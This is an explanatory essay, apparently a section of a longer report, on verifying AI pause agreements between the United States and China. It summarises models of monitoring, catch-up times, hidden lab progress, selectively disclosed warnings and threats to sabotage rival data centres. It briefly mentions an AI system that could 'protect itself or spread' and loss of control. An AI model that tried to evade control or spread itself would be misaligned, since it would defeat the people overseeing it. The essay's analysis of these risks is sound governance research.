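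A hotline call can't settle whether an attack has begun. An attacker would deny it as readily as an innocent government would, so a denial hardly changes the odds calculated earlier. A hotline is more useful when the caller can offer something the other side can check, such as the position of a submarine that has had an accident, or when the event is smaller than an attack. Before boarding the Chinese ship, American officials could have asked Beijing about its cargo and compared the answer with their own evidence.

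Shared warning data would come closest to an independent detector. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would compare launch data, but they never opened it. In a crisis, though, each side would depend on data that the other could falsify or cut off. Sharing data would work best against false alarms like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when neither side was attacking and both would have gained from proving it.

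## How much warning is there when the threat is the rival's own AI progress?

Launch notices and shared radar data help with weapons that already exist. A rival's AI research can also be a threat in itself, because a state far ahead in AI might build weapons that nobody else can counter, or lose control of a system that endangers everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives examples such as cyberweapons that could wreck a country's infrastructure and sensors that could find hidden submarines. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

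An extra hour or day of warning hardly matters here, because governments need weeks or months to negotiate or to restart a stopped research programme. But they may have only months, since AI now speeds up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a rival that went unnoticed for a month would make ten months' worth of ordinary progress.

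### How quickly a rival could catch up during a pause

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The United States and China would stop advancing their most capable systems from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long each country would have to react if the other secretly broke such an agreement.

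Gan's model covers the progress of AI from systems that can automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but half of the progress comes in the last three months. A government that wasn't convinced of the threat until its rival was halfway would have three months left.

One country leads by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the catch-up time is

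ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in the six months that the lead suggests.

The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed every 12. A follower that secretly restarts one year into the pause catches up in 8.61 months, and one that restarts after two years needs only 5.74, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

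The response window is the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before the rival catches up. Gan measures it as the catch-up time minus the implementation delay, the time the state needs to restart its own research. Suppose that inspectors take seven months to discover a breach and that restarting takes two. If the breach comes at the start of the pause, discovery gives a lead time of five months, three more than the state needs to restart. If the breach comes a year later, the lead time is only 1.6 months, so the discovery comes too late for the state to restart in time.

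### What monitoring has to achieve

Whether an agreement lasts depends on what each government would gain by breaking it. In Gan's example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't find out in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other discovers the breach within the response window, it restarts and both get 1.0. A government can then expect less from cheating than from complying if the chance of discovery is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

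That chance depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how long the window is. If monitoring detects a breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window therefore has to be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months.

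| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed (per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

*Gan's example, with no implementation delay. Racing pays 1.0.*

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going until month 31.8, when the model stops applying because the pause is due to end before a cheating state could catch up. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting.

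Restarting research faster also makes the agreement last longer, by about four months for each month saved. A one-month delay moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Gan finds that a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

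The monitoring in this model is good enough to deter cheating but gives poor warning. With a 32% chance of discovery, a breach succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breach at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. The agreement therefore protects a country only if its rival sees the stakes roughly as Gan assumes. A government that valued control of AI more highly, or worried less about accidents, might cheat anyway.

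### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, and the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. The game also leaves out the secrets a country might reveal by letting inspectors in.

The dates change a lot with these inputs. The payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. The underlying scenario puts the risk at 80%. At that level, a government that discovered a breach would at first prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable, and cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, cooperation ends almost immediately because avoiding a race is worth less.

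The follower is also very weak in the main example. The leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its computing power. If that share were about 7% and the follower copied correspondingly less, cooperation would end at month 8.0. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

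The leader might cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

It also isn't clear that being overtaken during a pause would be a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The response window matters only if the follower can benefit from a temporary lead, for example by using it to attack or make threats. The window gets shorter in every version Gan tests, so a fixed deadline for detecting breaches will eventually be too late, though the exact month when that happens is much less certain.

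### Progress hidden inside a laboratory

A rival can be further ahead than its public products suggest, and outsiders have to guess how far until it announces a result. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than any of its public ones, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, and each can threaten to race if the other does. But a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unobserved during that lag, and the lead it builds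 lasts after its rival starts racing.

A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive, but how much this matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, no agreement lasts, however short the lag, while a high enough risk means an agreement can last with any lag. In between, cooperation can survive only up to a maximum lag. With growth and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, raising an invented, constant risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that maximum about seven times as long. Better monitoring matters most in this middle range.

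Their model is more optimistic than Gan's in one way, because every breach is eventually discovered. They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal systems, much as inspectors would in a pause between states.

Knowing more about a rival can also increase the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes how both could occur in the same race. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years away from a decisive system, the leader can take time over safety. But if it shows that one side is about to succeed, the other may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose.

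### Warnings that rivals ignore or exploit

A laboratory that discovers a danger could warn its rival and suggest that both slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explains why this may fail. In the model, two competing labs each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they fear losing their place in the race, both demand such strong evidence before acting that even a compelling warning produces no joint action. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap".

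The cost-loss rule shows how competition could raise the probability of danger at which a lab should act. Suppose a safety project costs 6 and saves 60 if the danger is real, like mobilisation in the illustrative example. A lab without rivals should start the project when the probability of danger exceeds 0.1. If a lab with a rival would also lose 30 in competitive position by acting alone, its threshold is 36/60, or 0.6. Two such labs would both keep racing if the evidence put the probability at 0.5, although each would gain if they acted together.

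In the ICML model, labs can also destroy trust by disclosing only the evidence that makes a danger look worse. As an invented example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. One alarming result from a test that both labs chose in advance raises the probability to 53%. But if the disclosing lab can run ten independent tests and show only an alarming one, it will have an alarming result to show for 89% of harmless systems. The same result then raises the probability to just 22%, so the rival can reasonably ignore the warning even if the result is genuine.

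In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. By then the rival may have nearly built a similar system, so the most credible warnings may come late. Tests that both sides agree on in advance could make earlier warnings more credible.

A warning that the rival believes completely can also backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders protect themselves, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, and they stay silent more often. Paying labs to report doesn't solve the problem because, over a wide range, doubling what a lab gains by warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that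 each one makes the rival accelerate.

As a recent example of how quickly a competitor can react, Ding cites OpenAI, which reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours were about progress, not danger, so the example doesn't show that safety warnings speed up rivals. The model also doesn't imply that labs should withhold warnings. If a lab's only reason for warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to warn shows that the protection outweighs the extra racing. A confidential channel to defenders can also make each public warning less likely to provoke the rival.

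These models are about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think theirs might also apply to the United States and China. The problems of hidden progress and selective evidence probably apply to states too, since governments keep more secrets than companies and have more practice at deceiving each other. Spies may reveal a rival's progress sooner, but they can't easily share what they find without exposing their sources, which makes their warnings harder to verify.

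Governments also have different stakes from companies. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A government should count more of that harm, but it may also value military superiority far more than a company values market share. Laws can also force companies to disclose dangerous results. No authority can force the United States or China to disclose theirs, so each has to rely on agreements or threats to get the other to do it.

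### Threatening to sabotage a rival's programme

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, and that this expectation can deter the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

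Hendrycks and colleagues propose responses that escalate. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly degrade a rival's training runs through hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. The last step is wider hostilities. They consider data centres almost impossible to protect. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

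Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage depends on detecting its AI project and recognising the threat early enough to act before the system can protect itself or spread. An intelligence service can shorten its response time by gaining access to the rival's computers years in advance, but someone still has to decide when to use that access.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a worried government has reason to attack early. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival may take extreme preventive action because it believes American AI is a severe threat, even if the feared shift in power isn't technically possible. They suggest the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it wouldn't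 use powerful AI to threaten others.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of the objection. They want states to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Software might one day check a project's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. These measures would help a government tell an ordinary commercial service from a bid for dominance, but they don't settle how much progress should trigger an attack.

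Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But this unpredictability also means a state whose training run fails by chance may blame its rival and retaliate. Sabotage also can't deter a rival that never notices it, so an attack has to be visible enough to serve as a warning but not so visible that it starts a war.

The threat may also stop working as technology changes. According to Gan, the 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that deterrence can be temporary. If developers learn to train powerful systems with fewer chips spread over many sites, there will be no obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff shouldn't last for decades and want states to use it to develop ways of verifying each other's promises.

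They reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of cheating. But a government needs much the same information to decide whether to sabotage a project. Deterrence has the advantage that a state can get this information by spying, without its rival's consent. States could also use spies to verify a pause, so the two proposals are more similar than they seem.

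Sabotage could help sustain a pause. In Gan's example, a government caught cheating gets a payoff of 1.0, because both sides go back to racing. Suppose that sabotage reduced this to 0 without lowering the other side's payoff. A 22% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter cheating, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and cooperation could last until about month 30 instead of 18.9. It is generous to assume that sabotage wouldn't hurt the side that used it, since an attack on a data centre could start a war.

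### Would a limited disaster slow the race?

Some people expect a smaller AI disaster to act as a warning and persuade governments to stop. Tan argues that it wouldn't. In his model, two states each decide whether to deploy a powerful system first. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gains V and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose D. The payoffs are

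leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π. With invented values of 10 for I and 0.5 for π, a state should deploy for any prize above 20, whether D is 200 or 400. But if D is 200, deploying has a negative expected value unless the prize is above 220. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A limited disaster that only convinced governments that D was larger would widen this region without slowing anyone.

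Governments could also learn from a disaster that their systems are less safe than they thought. This would lower π, which doesn't cancel out. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the smallest prize that justifies deploying first rises from 20 to 40. A race for a prize of 100 would still go ahead unless π fell below 0.1.

The result also assumes that the follower faces the same risk of disaster as the leader, which is true only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose the rival will deploy with probability r if the state waits. With a prize of 100 and a D of 200, deploying gives −60 and waiting gives −100r, so the state should deploy only if r exceeds 0.6. If a limited disaster raises the state's estimate of D to 400, the threshold rises to 0.8. In this case, a larger feared loss encourages restraint, as does reliable evidence that the rival has stopped.

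Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that his model starts when a race is already under way. He contrasts his model with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before the race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the feared loss exceeds the advantage of being first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are already competing, but they can't race indefinitely when the risk is high, because a leader that slows down reduces the danger to itself. Whether a disaster slows a race therefore depends on whether the competitors can still change course and see each other do so.

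Sources disagree on whether the United States and China are in such a race. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* pointed to low government investment and to researchers who still moved between countries, and argued that no state is certain to race regardless of what its rival does. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also deny that the competition with China is a race. Official statements since then suggest that it is. Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". But that same month, the heads of several leading American AI companies voiced support for slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh describe.

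The winner may not take everything, either. If the follower would get a quarter of the prize, Tan's threshold for deploying first doubles, and if the two sides would share it equally, neither has a reason to hurry. The size of the prize also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race despite a negative expected payoff only when the market is above a critical size.

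None of these models covers how people would interpret a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon and AI companies then argue that they must hurry to build better defences. It suggests that a disaster would stop the race only if people were already worried about superintelligence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk: will society answer*, another LessWrong essay, adds that a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while barely slowing its development. A disaster would be more likely to slow a race if governments had already agreed how to respond and how to check that their rivals were doing the same.
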